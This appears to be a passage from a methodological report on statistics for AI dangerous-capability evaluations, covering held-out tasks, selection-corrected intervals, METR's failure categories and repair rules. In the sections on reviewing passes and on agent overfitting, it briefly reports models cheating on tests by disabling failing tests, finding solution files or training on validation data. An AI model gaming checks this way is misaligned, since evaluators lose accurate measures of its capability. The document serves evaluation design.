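Other thresholds have no number. For its highest level of cyber risk, OpenAI asks, among other things, whether a model can develop working attacks on "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places GPT-6 Astra at this level. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic doesn't make clear what result would have triggered its higher biology threshold. A qualitative threshold may describe the danger better than a pass rate, but outsiders can't calculate how often the test would miss that danger.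 Evaluators who decide what counts as enough only after seeing the results can also choose whether the model crosses the threshold.

### Searching on a related suite

The best remedy is often to search on a different suite and keep all of the small one for confirmation. Wei and colleagues used a set of 200 hacking puzzles from a university competition and Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from four other competitions. An evaluator could tune a configuration on the 200 puzzles and then test it on all 40 in Cybench.

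A configuration that does well on one suite may do less well on another, so the winner will usually lose part of its advantage. With 20 configurations, 4,000 search runs and the same illustrative variances, the winner of a search on 200 tasks is expected to be 8.2 points better than average on that suite. If the configurations' true rates on the two suites have a correlation of 0.7, its expected advantage on the small suite is 5.7 points. Using the same 4,000 runs to search on 20 tasks from the small suite would give an expected advantage there of 6.9 points.

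However, keeping all 40 tasks for confirmation cuts the half-width from 16.5 to 11.7 points, which outweighs the lost advantage. On these assumptions, searching elsewhere gives the higher lower bound if the correlation is above about 0.25. A low correlation is still a problem if the aim is to find the model's best performance, because the confirmation would precisely measure a weak configuration.

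The search and confirmation suites also have to be separate. ExploitGym has 181 targets in Chrome's JavaScript engine, so it is well suited to a search that will be confirmed on ExploitBench's 41 vulnerabilities in the same software. The evaluator would first need to remove any bugs that appear in both suites, along with closely related ones. The evaluator should also run the starting configuration on the confirmation suite.

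### Writing new tasks

Only adding new tasks lowers the minimum uncertainty about the general rate without changing the claim. New tasks should go to the confirmation set first, because the search can use extra runs instead. With ten runs per task, adding 35 tasks to a confirmation set of 20 would reduce the interval's half-width to 10 points, provided the new tasks aren't near-copies of existing ones.

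New tasks can also fix a suite that has become too easy. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* restates OpenAI's results, in which the model scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version with vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. The new vulnerabilities may be harder, or the model may have learned about the old ones in training. Either way, only the new version could still show improvement.

### Giving partial credit

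Partial credit can give more information per task. ExploitBench awards up to 16 flags for steps toward a full exploit, so the flags record how far a model got even if it fails every task. This helps when nearly every full attempt in a search fails, because pass-or-fail scores would give the proposer almost no way to rank configurations.

But partial credit can also hide important differences. On the Firefox suite, a full exploit earns 1 point and a substantial partial success earns 0.5. Claude Mythos 5 produced full exploits in 88.4% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 52.4%, a gap of 36 percentage points. Including partial credit shrinks the gap to about 19 points, because Opus 5 often partly succeeded. Similarly, Anthropic reports that every language model tested on ExploitBench could trigger the bugs, but only those since Claude Opus 4.6 made progress on the harder steps that follow.

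The 16 flags in one task aren't independent, because failing an early step usually prevents the later steps. An evaluator should average the flags within each task and calculate the uncertainty across tasks. The Wilson formula is designed for passes and failures, so it doesn't apply to these averages. If the danger threshold concerns full exploits, the confirmation should report them separately, even if the search used partial credit.

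### Claiming less

An evaluator who can't get more tasks can limit the claim to the existing ones, either by reporting the pass rate on those tasks with its narrower margin of error or by listing the tasks the model solved at least once.

In Irregular's tests on CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on nine of the ten scenarios, so it can carry out those nine simulated attacks. Its 59% average is a less certain guide to other attacks, because with ten tasks and the illustrative variances, even unlimited runs would leave a confidence interval with a half-width of about 22 points. Anthropic has added the same suite to its own reports. Results from more models will make comparisons on those ten scenarios more useful, but they won't make the scenarios more representative of real attacks.

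### When not to split

Splitting is unnecessary if no search took place on the suite. An evaluator who fixes one configuration in advance, or finds it on another suite, should confirm it on all 40 tasks. An evaluator who only wants to list the tasks the model can solve should also use all 40.

A claim about the average pass rate on these exact tasks doesn't need held-out tasks. The evaluator can search on all 40 and then rerun the frozen winner on them with fresh seeds, because any fit to those tasks is part of the rate being measured. With ten new runs per task, the half-width of the confidence interval is about 3.4 points.

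Claims about further tasks are harder to support. Testing the winning configuration on 20 held-out tasks, with ten runs per task, gives an unbiased score with a standard error of 8.4 points. Rerunning it on all 40 search tasks lowers the standard error to about 6 points, but the score is still inflated because the search chose a configuration that suits those tasks. The rerun is more accurate on average if that inflation is less than about 6 points.

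In the illustrative example, only about 2 points of inflation remain after the rerun, so the rerun would be more accurate than the split. Inflation that small is plausible when the evaluator compares a few similar configurations written in advance, but much less plausible after a long adaptive search. Even with 64 selection items, Hu and Tang's winning instructions scored 5 to 12 points too high, mostly because of fit to those items. With 40 tasks and a proposer that reads transcripts, the evaluator should expect enough inflation to justify a split or a separate search suite.

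The rerun's remaining error makes the score too high, so the evaluator shouldn't use that score as a lower bound on the general rate, even if it is more accurate on average. With cross-fitting or selection-corrected intervals, the evaluator can use all 40 tasks while dealing with that bias. If the suite has only two or three relevant tasks, they can't support a general pass rate however they are divided, and the evaluator should report each result separately.

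## Estimating the winner's score without setting tasks aside

Holding out half of a 40-task suite leaves only 20 tasks for the search and 20 for the confirmation. Several statistical methods avoid this by using every task both to choose the winner and to estimate its true rate, but each requires a second search, a list of candidates fixed in advance, or a selection rule that someone can write down.

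### Cross-fitting

In cross-fitting, the evaluator divides the tasks into halves A and B, searches on A, and confirms the winner on B. The evaluator then runs a second search from scratch on B, confirms its winner on A, and averages the two confirmation scores. Every task contributes to the estimate, but neither winner is scored on tasks used in its own search. With 40 tasks, ten runs per task and the illustrative variances used earlier, the 95% interval is about ±12 points, compared with ±16.5 for one winner confirmed on 20 tasks.

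The cross-fitted average estimates how well the search procedure does with 20 tasks, and doesn't describe a particular configuration. If one winner scores 45% and the other 65%, the estimate is 55%, which may be wrong for both. An evaluator who wants to publish a configuration would probably run a third search on all 40 tasks, and the winner of that search would have no confirmation score. With 20 configurations and a spread of 5 points in their true rates, this third winner would on average be about 1 point better than the first two.

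The usual error bar is also slightly too narrow when candidates are close, because it is calculated as if the two confirmation scores were independent. Suppose two candidates are equally good. If one does better on both halves, both searches pick it, and both confirmation scores tend to be too high. If each does better on one half, each search picks the candidate that does worse on the other half, and both scores tend to be too low. Berman and colleagues calculate that the true variance in this case is 1 + 1/π (about 1.32) times the usual figure, so a nominal 95% interval would contain the true score about 91% of the time. For 20 equally good candidates, the same reasoning gives a factor of about 1.18.

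Keeping the searches separate is a bigger practical problem. An engineer who has spent two weeks debugging agents on half A can't steer the search on half B, because half A would then no longer be held out for confirming the second winner. Cross-fitting a human-steered search therefore takes two teams. An automated proposer can restart with an empty memory, so the main extra work is running the second search.

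### Two kinds of coverage

The other methods need only one search and give an interval for its winner, but they offer different guarantees. Neufeld and colleagues distinguish two:

- An interval has 95% unconditional coverage if, over many repetitions of the whole search, it contains the true rate of whichever configuration won at least 95% of the time.
- It has 95% conditional coverage if the same is true when counting only the repetitions that one particular configuration won, whichever configuration that is.

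Conditional coverage implies unconditional coverage, but the reverse does not hold. Ordinary intervals can lack both. In the earlier simulation, which had 100 equally good candidates, they almost always missed the winner's true value.

In another simulation, Neufeld and colleagues made one candidate better than all the others by four standard errors and used 90% intervals that correct for the number of candidates. The intervals contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate won. In those cases, an evaluator would be wrong about which candidate is best and too often wrong about how good the chosen one is. Neufeld and colleagues therefore prefer conditional coverage, though they concede that requiring it can make the interval too wide to be of much use.

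Unconditional coverage is probably enough for most capability reports. A regulator who receives a hundred of them wants few of the intervals to be wrong, and doesn't much care which prompt won each search. Conditional coverage matters more if other people will use the winning configuration.

### Simultaneous intervals

The wider intervals suggested earlier for three finalists come from a simultaneous correction, which can also cover every candidate in a search. The winner's interval is then likely to contain its true score, whichever candidate wins. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% error rate equally among the candidates. With 20 candidates fixed in advance, each gets 0.25%, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 3.02. In the coin example, a winner that passes 26 of 40 tasks has an ordinary interval of 50% to 80% and a simultaneous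 one of 41% to 89%.

The Bonferroni correction is valid even though the candidates share tasks, because it holds for any correlation between their scores. An evaluator who knows how strongly the scores are correlated can use a smaller multiplier. With the illustrative variances and five runs per task, shared task difficulty accounts for about two thirds of the variance in each score, and the multiplier falls to about 2.8.

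These intervals are somewhat wider than necessary because they extend equally far in both directions, even though the winner's score is probably too high. Perry, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Infer-and-widen, or not?*, compared symmetric intervals with ones that account for the direction of the bias. They used 100 equally good candidates and added some random noise to the selection. Even the narrowest symmetric interval with the required coverage, which they could find only because they knew the true values, was wider on average than the interval that accounted for direction.

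The Bonferroni correction also widens the interval as much for a hopeless candidate as for a close rival. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, propose a "zoom correction" that allocates most of the permitted error to candidates near the top. As the winner's lead grows, the interval approaches the ordinary one, and it remains valid for any relationship between the scores. But the lead has to be very large to help with a lower bound. According to their formula, a rival stops affecting the lower limit only when it trails the winner by about eight standard errors. That is over 60 points on a 40-task suite with one run per task, and about 20 points with 400 tasks.

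### Conditional and hybrid intervals

A conditional interval takes account of how the winner was able to win. Suppose it scored 65% and the runner-up 60%. If the winner had scored less than 60%, the evaluator would be asking about a different configuration. The winning score is therefore a draw from only the part of the bell curve above 60%. For a winner with true rate μ and standard error σ, a score of y and a runner-up's score of l, the chance of doing at least this well is

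P(score ≥ y, given score > l) = [1 − Φ((y − μ)/σ)] / [1 − Φ((l − μ)/σ)],

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. The 95% interval contains every μ for which this chance is between 2.5% and 97.5%. The value of μ that makes it 50% is a corrected estimate of the winner's rate.

The interval becomes very wide when the top two scores are close. Suppose the winner scored 65% and the runner-up 62.5%, a difference of one task. A configuration with a true rate of 20% would almost never score above 62.5%, but if it did, it would have about a 16% chance of scoring 65% or more. We therefore can't rule out a true rate of 20%, or even zero, from the winner's score.

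| Runner-up's score | Corrected estimate | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62.5% | 50% | −28% to 78% | 36% to 79% |
| 60% | 59% | 18% to 80% | 36% to 80% |
| 55% | 64% | 39% to 80% | 40% to 81% |
| 50% | 65% | 46% to 80% | 45% to 81% |

*95% intervals for a winner that scores 65% on 40 tasks, with a standard error of 7.9 points. Normal approximation with independent scores; the hybrid intervals assume 20 candidates.*

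Near ties are normal in a search among similar configurations. With 20 equally good ones, the average gap between the top two is 3.6 points, or about one and a half tasks. The corrected estimate is also unstable. If the runner-up passes one more task, the estimate can fall from 59% to 50% even though the winner's results haven't changed.

The hybrid method, by Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, limits how wide the conditional interval can get. In the version that Berman and colleagues describe, the evaluator uses a tenth of the permitted error on a very wide simultaneous interval, here 3.66 standard errors on each side. The evaluator then uses the remaining error to calculate a conditional interval that can't extend outside the simultaneous one. In a near tie, this raises the lower limit from below zero to 36%. But the plain simultaneous interval has a lower limit of 41% in every row of the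 table, so the hybrid improves on that limit only when the winner has a clear lead. The hybrid also guarantees only unconditional coverage.

Berman and colleagues' simulations, with two treatments and 20 to 100 observations, gave much the same pattern for intervals as for the predictions described earlier. Sample splitting works well when the treatments are equal, and the ordinary method works well when they are very different. For moderate differences, they recommend the hybrid or a method of their own, but this is hard to apply because the evaluator doesn't know the difference in advance. With pass-or-fail outcomes and few observations, the intervals from both sample splitting and the hybrid contained the true value too rarely. For sample splitting, the likely cause is the ordinary interval they put around the second score, so a Wilson interval should help.

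The paper's own method, which uses empirical likelihood, kept coverage close to 95%. It measures how far the observed results would have to be reweighted to produce a given true rate. It is unsuitable for a saturated suite because no reweighting of 20 passes can produce a failure, so the interval would again run from 100% to 100%. The method also assumes separate observations for each treatment, whereas configurations in a search usually share tasks.

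### Data carving and randomised selection

After an ordinary split, the search half is not used in the final estimate, even though it usually contains more information than was needed to choose the winner. Data carving, a method by Fithian, Sun and Taylor that Neufeld and colleagues review, uses this leftover information. The evaluator chooses the winner on one part of the data, then estimates its true rate from all of the data, adjusting for its having won on the first part. In the example with 20 search tasks, 20 held-out tasks and ten runs per task, carving could at best reduce the half-width from 16.5 to 11.7 points, if the winner was obvious. In a near tie, it would gain little. Carving is always at least as informative as the split it starts from, but the calculation is difficult and software for it isn't readily available.

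Choosing the winner partly at random can also avoid extremely wide intervals. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) replace "take the highest score" with a weighted lottery. With the setting from their simulations and 20 candidates, a score one standard deviation higher (measured across the 20 scores) makes a candidate 20 times as likely to be picked. The evaluator designed the lottery, so the correction can use its exact probabilities. The lottery also removes the sharp cutoff at the runner-up's score that made the conditional interval so wide.

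In their simulations, the lottery picked winners whose observed scores were close to the highest, and choosing on half the data did noticeably worse. When the contest was close and scores were normally distributed, standard conditional intervals were about 5.5 times as long as theirs. With pass-or-fail data, they were 1.7 times as long.

Bakshi and colleagues also apply the method to leaderboards that rank models by head-to-head comparisons. In simulated tournaments with wins, losses and draws, standard conditional intervals for the top three were twice as long as theirs when the contest was close and 1.3 times as long when it wasn't. A leaderboard suits the method because its list of models is fixed before the final ranking. An evaluator could use the same random draw to choose among configurations written in advance, but must draw only once, because drawing again after an unwelcome result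 would change the probabilities on which the correction depends.

### What goes wrong in an AI-driven search

These corrections require knowing which configurations could have won, or how the winner was chosen. Both are hard to establish when a language model writes new configurations in response to earlier scores.

A simultaneous correction has to cover every configuration the search could have produced, not just the ones it tried. Suppose a search runs for 20 rounds and the proposer learns only whether the loop accepted each variation. Even if the proposer's random choices are fixed in advance, different sequences of accept-or-reject decisions could lead it to about a million configurations (2²⁰). Correcting for all of them raises the multiplier to about 5.5 and the half-width in the coin example to 43 points. If the proposer reads transcripts, there are so many possible configurations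 that the correction is useless.

Conditional methods and carving need the probability that the same configuration would still have won if its scores had been different. In an adaptive search, different scores would lead to different feedback and then different rivals. The evaluator could try to estimate this probability by repeating the search with many sets of simulated results, but that would take far more resources than writing new tasks. If an engineer dropped a candidate because its transcripts looked messy, the evaluator may have no rule to apply when repeating the search. Neufeld and colleagues say that unrecorded exploration of this kind is unlikely to suit a fully conditional analysis. The lottery doesn't solve the problem either, because it makes only the final choice random in a known way and doesn't account for how the candidates were produced.

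The conditional formula above assumes independent scores. Shared tasks can make scores correlated, but Bakshi and colleagues' version allows for this if the evaluator can estimate the correlation. A configuration written to fit particular tasks, such as one with the file-format hint mentioned earlier, is a harder problem. A correction that treats it as written beforehand will not account for its advantage on those tasks.

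Splitting the runs doesn't remove this advantage. A related method, data thinning, divides each observation into two independent parts, one for choosing and one for estimating. A single pass or fail can't be divided this way, but ten runs of a task can, for example into five for the search and five for the confirmation. This is equivalent to rerunning the same task with fresh seeds.

Held-out tasks avoid all these difficulties. Once the configuration is frozen, its result on a fresh task depends only on the configuration, the task and the randomness of the run, so it doesn't matter how many candidates the search tried or whether an engineer picked the winner on a hunch. As Neufeld and colleagues point out, a standard interval calculated on the data not used for selection has conditional coverage even when the selection is improvised and adaptive.

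### When a correction is the better buy

A correction can work better than splitting the tasks when the suite is small and the evaluator wrote a short list of configurations in advance. Suppose the evaluator runs 20 such configurations five times each on all 40 tasks and applies the Bonferroni correction to the winner. With the illustrative variances and a spread of 5 points, the expected lower bound is about 7 points below the average configuration's true rate, compared with about 10 and 8 points for the two splits in the previous section. Allowing for the correlation between scores raises the corrected bound to about 6 points below that rate. The advantage over the better split is small, but the evaluator can also use all 40 tasks to choose the winner.

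A correction also adds little uncertainty when one candidate is far ahead, as when a search repairs a broken adapter and the score jumps from 19% to 73%. If the other candidates were listed in advance and score no better than the broken one, the conditional interval is almost the same as the ordinary one, and holding out tasks would mainly widen the error bar.

When the search has used every task and nobody can write more, an evaluator can rerun the winner with fresh seeds and publish a simultaneous interval based on the number of configurations tried. That interval has no coverage guarantee after an adaptive search, so the evaluator should present it as a partial correction and state how many configurations the search tried and what feedback the proposer received.

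## Repairs, reruns and repeated use of the held-out tasks

An evaluator who decides how to treat questionable failures after seeing the results is also choosing the score. Suppose a configuration scored 65% in its search but passes only 8 of 20 held-out tasks, or 40%. Five of its 12 failures may have had little to do with ability. The transcripts show that the server crashed in two of those runs, and that in the other three the model wrote a tool call (its request for the scaffold to run a tool) in the wrong format. If the evaluator changes nothing, the score stays at 40%. If the evaluator reruns the five tasks and two succeed, it rises to 50%. Counting all five as passes raises it to 65%, the same as the search score.

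### METR's three kinds of failure

METR's 2024 elicitation guidelines were an early attempt at a complete set of rules for this situation. METR wanted a test score that reflects what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work on its setup, without making the evaluator do all of that work. Evaluators first improve the agent on a development set and then run it on a test set. They sort failures by how easily more work would fix them:

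- A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any set of tasks. METR's examples include crashes, instructions cut off by a bug, ethical refusals, simple formatting errors and not knowing the current date.
- A real failure has no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in a long task.
- A tradeoff has an easy fix for the task at hand, but that fix may cause failures elsewhere. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, for example, but checking less would hurt it on tasks that need care.

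During development, evaluators fix every spurious failure. They also work on the other failures until they have addressed all the major types, or the top five if new types keep appearing. On the test set, they still repair spurious failures but leave real ones alone. They can either repair tradeoff failures at test time or try to solve them during development and accept any that remain.

METR allows three kinds of repair at test time. The evaluator can fix the cause and rerun the task, correct the mistake by hand and let the run continue, or count the run as a success.

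The categories are not always obvious. METR considers a model's bad habit spurious if the model keeps erring in the same direction and an attentive person without special expertise could spot and correct it. Always expecting tasks to be easier than they are is therefore a spurious problem, while guessing sometimes too high and sometimes too low how many tokens an approach will need is a real one. METR treats a browsing tool's failure to display one particular website as a tradeoff rather than a bug, because the fix might be special code for that site.

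METR had not tried the scheme in a full evaluation and had no experimental evidence that failures fall naturally into these groups. It called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". It suggested checking the classifications by letting another team try to improve the model's performance. If that team quickly fixes many failures that the evaluators called real, the evaluators classified them wrongly.

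### How repairs can inflate a score

Some of the increase from repairs is legitimate. If a configuration would pass 50% of its runs without crashes, and random crashes spoil 10% of the runs, it scores 45% on average. Rerunning the crashed tasks raises the average to 50%. Counting the crashed runs as passes gives 55%, which is too high because half of them would have failed.

Reviewers will also mistake some ordinary failures for spurious ones. Rerunning these gives the configuration a second chance, while its lucky passes stand. On a task with pass probability p, the chance of failing and then passing is p(1 − p), which is the run noise variance defined earlier. If reviewers wrongly rerun a share g of ordinary failures, the score therefore rises on average by

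g × run variance.

With the illustrative run variance of 0.12, wrongly rerunning a fifth of the failures adds 2.4 points to the pass rate. Rerunning every failure adds 12 points and turns the pass rate into pass@2. At a 50% pass rate, counting a fifth of the failures as passes adds 10 points, compared with 2.4 for rerunning them.

Checking only the failures also biases the score. In its companion protocol for testing AI agents, METR has someone read the transcripts of runs that didn't get the maximum score. Suppose 100 of 200 runs truly succeed, but the grader rejects 10 correct solutions and accepts 10 incorrect ones. The errors cancel, leaving the correct score of 50%. If the evaluator fixes only the wrong rejections, the score rises to 55%.

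METR deliberately makes it harder to lower a score than to raise one. Researchers may not use their discretion over reruns and exclusions to reduce the total, and METR treats a much lower score after such changes as evidence of gaming. If evaluators suspect that a bug produced false successes, METR recommends changing and rerunning the task only if it clearly differs from its specification or a new test with humans shows that it has become much easier. To exclude a task because the model memorised it, evaluators need specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations from a known solution, and not just a surprisingly high score.

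These rules suit METR's purpose. METR is trying to estimate what a model could do with a better setup, and a developer may want a dangerous model to look weak. But someone who has spent weeks searching for a good configuration has the opposite incentive, because a high confirmation score makes the search look successful. The same rules would not guard against that person's bias toward a high score.

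### A frozen score and a repaired score

The evaluator can avoid much of this problem by reporting two scores. The frozen score measures how often the configuration works exactly as the search left it. For this score, the evaluator may correct faults outside the configuration, such as a server crash or a grading error. A badly formatted tool call counts as a failure, because the same thing would happen to anyone else who used the configuration. The repaired score measures what the configuration can do after easy fixes.

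| What went wrong | METR's category | Frozen score | Repaired score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server crashed | Spurious | Rerun | Rerun |
| The grader rejected a correct answer | Spurious | Correct the grade | Correct the grade |
| The scaffold cut off the instructions | Spurious | Failure | Fix and rerun |
| The model formatted a tool call wrongly | Spurious | Failure | Fix and rerun |
| The browser couldn't display one website | Tradeoff | Failure | Follow the rule chosen in development |
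| The model misunderstood a technical concept | Real | Failure | Failure |

*METR's categories, with a suggested treatment for each score.*

In the opening example, suppose one of the two crashed tasks succeeds when rerun, and one of the three formatting failures succeeds after a fix. The frozen score is then 45% and the repaired score is 50%. The frozen score is the confirmation score, but the repaired score is more relevant to an attacker who would notice the formatting problem and correct it.

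A fix to the prompt or scaffold creates a new configuration, so the evaluator should ideally rerun all 20 tasks, not just the three that failed. For example, a longer reminder about formatting uses tokens and might cause a task that previously passed to fail. The starting configuration should get the same repairs. Otherwise, the winner's measured gain over it will include the benefit of the repairs as well as that of the search.

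### Keeping repairs honest

Evaluators should write the repair rules before the confirmation, and can include them in the kind of advance registration that Carro and colleagues propose. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), which tests rules for letting a model stop reasoning early, gives an example of such a commitment. Before looking at held-out data, the experimenters set three standards and promised to report the results for all three, without relaxing any standard that no rule met. They also recorded a hash of the chosen rules, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone edits the file. No rule met the conservative standard, and they reported this as a finding. They kept the record in their own project files, but others could check it more easily if it were deposited with an outside registry.

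The people who classify failures should not know which configuration produced a run or how close that configuration's total score is to a danger threshold. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a reporting format for AI evaluations, includes a question about whether graders knew which system or condition they were judging. But hiding too much can make the reviews worse. When NIST used AI models to review transcripts, the models had trouble judging whether a run had succeeded until NIST gave them the outcome. On hacking puzzles, they wrongly flagged legitimate solutions as unintended ones, and became much more reliable once they had the intended solutions. Reviewers should therefore see the task's solution, and the outcome if they need it, but not the configuration's name or its total score.

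Evaluators should review passes as well as failures. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that models sometimes pass by searching for the answers online, disabling a failing test or finding a solution file left in the test environment. Running 20 tasks ten times each on two configurations produces 400 transcripts. If there are too many to read, evaluators can draw random samples of passes and failures and apply the same rules to both. The network suggests searching for refusals by keyword and using AI models to scan for cheating, after comparing the models' judgments with human ones on a representative sample.

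Large differences between runs can also point to a fault. METR gives the example of an agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task. The task may be ambiguous, the environment may sometimes crash, or the agent may sometimes guess correctly. An evaluator who finds a fault should rerun the task for every configuration, including the runs that scored 9 and 8.

### Rerunning an unclear result

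The confidence interval can include the danger threshold even when nothing has gone wrong in the evaluation. If a safety case needs 95% confidence that a model is below the threshold, METR's companion protocol lets the evaluator either rerun all the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold, with a correction for early stopping, or treat the model as above the threshold.

The correction is necessary because repeated checks raise the error rate. Rerunning the same tasks doesn't make them more representative. If the claim covers more than the tasks in the suite and the score is near the threshold, the evaluator has to find more tasks or treat the model as dangerous.

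### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance covers finding and recording faults more fully than which faults an evaluator may repair after the final test. AISI's elicitation checklist includes detecting and fixing "egregious failures", avoiding data leakage and running a pilot study. Formatting problems are best found in a pilot on development tasks, because fixing them there doesn't affect the confirmation. AISI also has its researchers report both negative and positive results, which helps a team keep track of how many configurations it tried.

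AISI has increasingly analysed transcripts as well as measuring pass rates. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* gives two reasons: software bugs can stop a model from solving a task, and a pass rate alone doesn't show how much more the model could achieve with a better setup.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives more detailed advice on debugging in its 2026 guidance. It recommends that evaluators start with small runs to catch faults early, and label each log as a debugging, development or final test run. When they find a problem, they should document it, decide whether to rerun the affected part and record what they changed. They should also compare early results with published ones, because a provider may be serving a degraded version of the model. The network describes preregistration as best practice and defines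 it broadly, as agreeing on the experiments and even draft reports of the results before getting access to the model.

This leaves the evaluator to decide which failures justify a rerun. The network also recommends categorising failures so that evaluators can address them in later versions of the test procedure. That is good advice for development runs, but if evaluators use failures on the held-out tasks this way, those tasks become part of the search.

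The network's document formally excludes tests of AI agents, although it says many of its practices apply to them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) calls it the network's first guidance document and says that members will pay particular attention to agents in further work. In the United States, NIST published a voluntary draft guide in January 2026 that covers both language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asks readers which of the guide's practices are established and which are still emerging. Evaluators who test agents for dangerous capabilities therefore still have to write many of the repair rules themselves.

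### How held-out tasks become search tasks

An evaluator who sees a disappointing confirmation score may go back to the search, find a new winner and test it on the same held-out tasks. The first score has then influenced which configuration the evaluator reports, even if nobody read the transcripts, because the decision to keep searching depended on that score.

Suppose the evaluator accepts a configuration that passes at least 12 of 20 tasks. A configuration with a true pass rate of 50% will do so about 25% of the time. If the evaluator can return to the search and try up to five such configurations, each on 20 tasks, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 77%.

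Reading transcripts from held-out tasks compromises the evaluation more than seeing a score does, because an engineer can then write hints for particular tasks. If an engineer adds such hints, the evaluator should move the tasks into the search set and test the new configuration on fresh ones.

### The one-bit ladder

When fresh tasks are scarce, the evaluator can limit how much the search learns from each look. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, study a method called the ladder mechanism. It is a variation on a 2015 method by Blum and Hardt, which returned a rounded score. Their version returns only one bit of information, "improved" or "not improved":

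1. Before the search, the evaluator sets a maximum number of queries and a maximum number of improvements.
2. The search submits a candidate, and separate software scores it on the held-out items without showing the score.
3. If the candidate beats the best score so far, the software stores it as the new best and answers "improved". Otherwise it answers "not improved".
4. The search uses the answer to choose its next candidate. It stops when it reaches either limit.

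The search can still adapt, but the held-out items can affect it only through this sequence of answers. If its other random choices stay the same, a given sequence always leads to the same candidate. In principle, someone could therefore list every possible winner before scoring anything on the held-out items. With 95% confidence, the error in the best candidate's score at every improvement is then at most

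√(ln(2N/δ) / (2n)).

Here n is the number of held-out items and ln is the natural logarithm. N is the number of answer sequences that could lead to the improvement in question, and δ is the error probability allowed for that improvement. The first candidate always counts as an improvement because there is nothing to beat. With a maximum of T queries, the number of sequences leading to improvement number j is therefore

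N = C(T − 1, j − 1).

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 queries and seven improvements, and divided a total error probability of 5% equally among the seven, so δ = 0.05/7. N rises from 1 for the first improvement to about 14 million for the seventh, but the error bound only doubles because N enters it through a logarithm.

| Held-out items | First improvement | Seventh improvement |
|---|---|---|
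| 5,000 | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| 200 | 12 | 23 |
| 40 | 27 | 53 |

*Maximum error in percentage points, with 50 queries, seven improvements and 95% confidence overall.*

The guarantee is useful with 5,000 items, but with 40, a score of 50% at the seventh improvement is consistent with any true rate from 0% to 100%. Bertran and colleagues also derive a tighter version for pass-or-fail results. It roughly halves the error when accuracy is around 94%, but for that same score of 20 out of 40, it still allows true rates from 9% to 91%.

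A shorter ladder gives a smaller error. With at most five queries and two improvements on 40 tasks, the original formula gives errors of 23 and 27 points. The same kind of calculation gives 21 points when the tasks are used only once, to test one configuration. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from having only 40 tasks, and a few one-bit answers add little to it.

The ladder also doesn't remove the winner's curse. If 50 equally good configurations each pass half the time, the best score on 40 tasks will be about 18 points too high on average. The formula bounds this error but doesn't correct the score. The guarantee also fails if the evaluator chooses the limits after seeing the answers, or if information about the held-out items reaches the search in some other way, such as through transcripts or the model's training data.

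### Why the agents overfit so little

Bertran and colleagues tested the ladder with AI agents built on Claude Opus. The agents revised programs that train machine-learning models, using eight datasets that included images, text and census records. Each dataset had training data, a validation set for feedback and a holdout set that the agents never used.

The agents overfit very little under ordinary conditions. Their validation and holdout results stayed close on all eight datasets, even when they received the full validation score after each attempt in searches of up to several hundred rounds. Agents that received only one-bit answers did as well or slightly better on the holdout data. On the five classification datasets, their validation and holdout scores differed by at most 1.9 points.

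Bertran and colleagues' proposed explanation is that successful strategies are short. To test this, they had one agent summarise a strategy in 32 tokens and gave the summary to a new agent that had access to the training data but not the validation set. For 38 of 41 improvements, the new agent's result was no more than 5% worse than the original. A 32-token summary can name a type of model and a few settings, but it has little room for facts about particular validation examples.

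They then tried to make the agents overfit by giving them the validation examples and labels and telling them to maximise validation performance "at all costs". For some datasets they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. For 38 of 102 improvements, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the holdout result. The agents had found that they could train directly on the validation data. New agents working from 128-token summaries reproduced none of those 38 results, as the explanation predicts, and failed to reproduce 6 of the other 64.

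Bertran and colleagues changed several conditions at once in this experiment, so it can't show how much each contributed. On three datasets, though, they kept the validation set at full size and changed only the access and the instructions, and the agents still trained on the validation data. Restricting access therefore looks more important than relying on agents not to exploit what they can see.

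### Why small suites are less safe

The validation sets in the main experiments had between 5,000 and 50,000 examples, apart from one language dataset with 5 million tokens. Chance has little effect on scores from sets that large. If 50 equally good candidates each had a true accuracy of 50%, the best score on 5,000 examples would be about 1.6 points too high on average, compared with about 18 points on 40 tasks. Little overfitting on the large sets therefore doesn't mean the same search would be safe on a small suite.

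Short strategies don't solve the problem either. Hu and Tang's winning instructions were only about 120 words long, but their scores on small selection sets were badly inflated, because a search can pick a short instruction that happens to suit those tasks.

Capability searches may also give the proposer more information than the agents had in the ordinary experiments. A proposer that reads held-out transcripts sees the tasks and how the agent failed at them. This is closer to the level of access in the stress test, although the proposer usually can't train a model on the answers.

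An evaluator with a few dozen held-out tasks should therefore plan to use them for one confirmation. If a second attempt may be needed, the evaluator can reserve a separate batch for it before the search starts, but each batch will then give a less precise result. Alternatively, the evaluator can fix a small number of configurations in advance and widen the intervals to cover all of them.

A team can reuse held-out tasks to test a new model if nothing from the earlier confirmation influenced that model's configuration. But teams often reuse a scaffold from one model to the next. If an engineer improved the scaffold after reading the old model's failures on held-out tasks, those tasks are no longer held out for the new model, even though it has never attempted them. A log of who saw which results, and what they changed afterwards, lets a later team work out which tasks it can still use.
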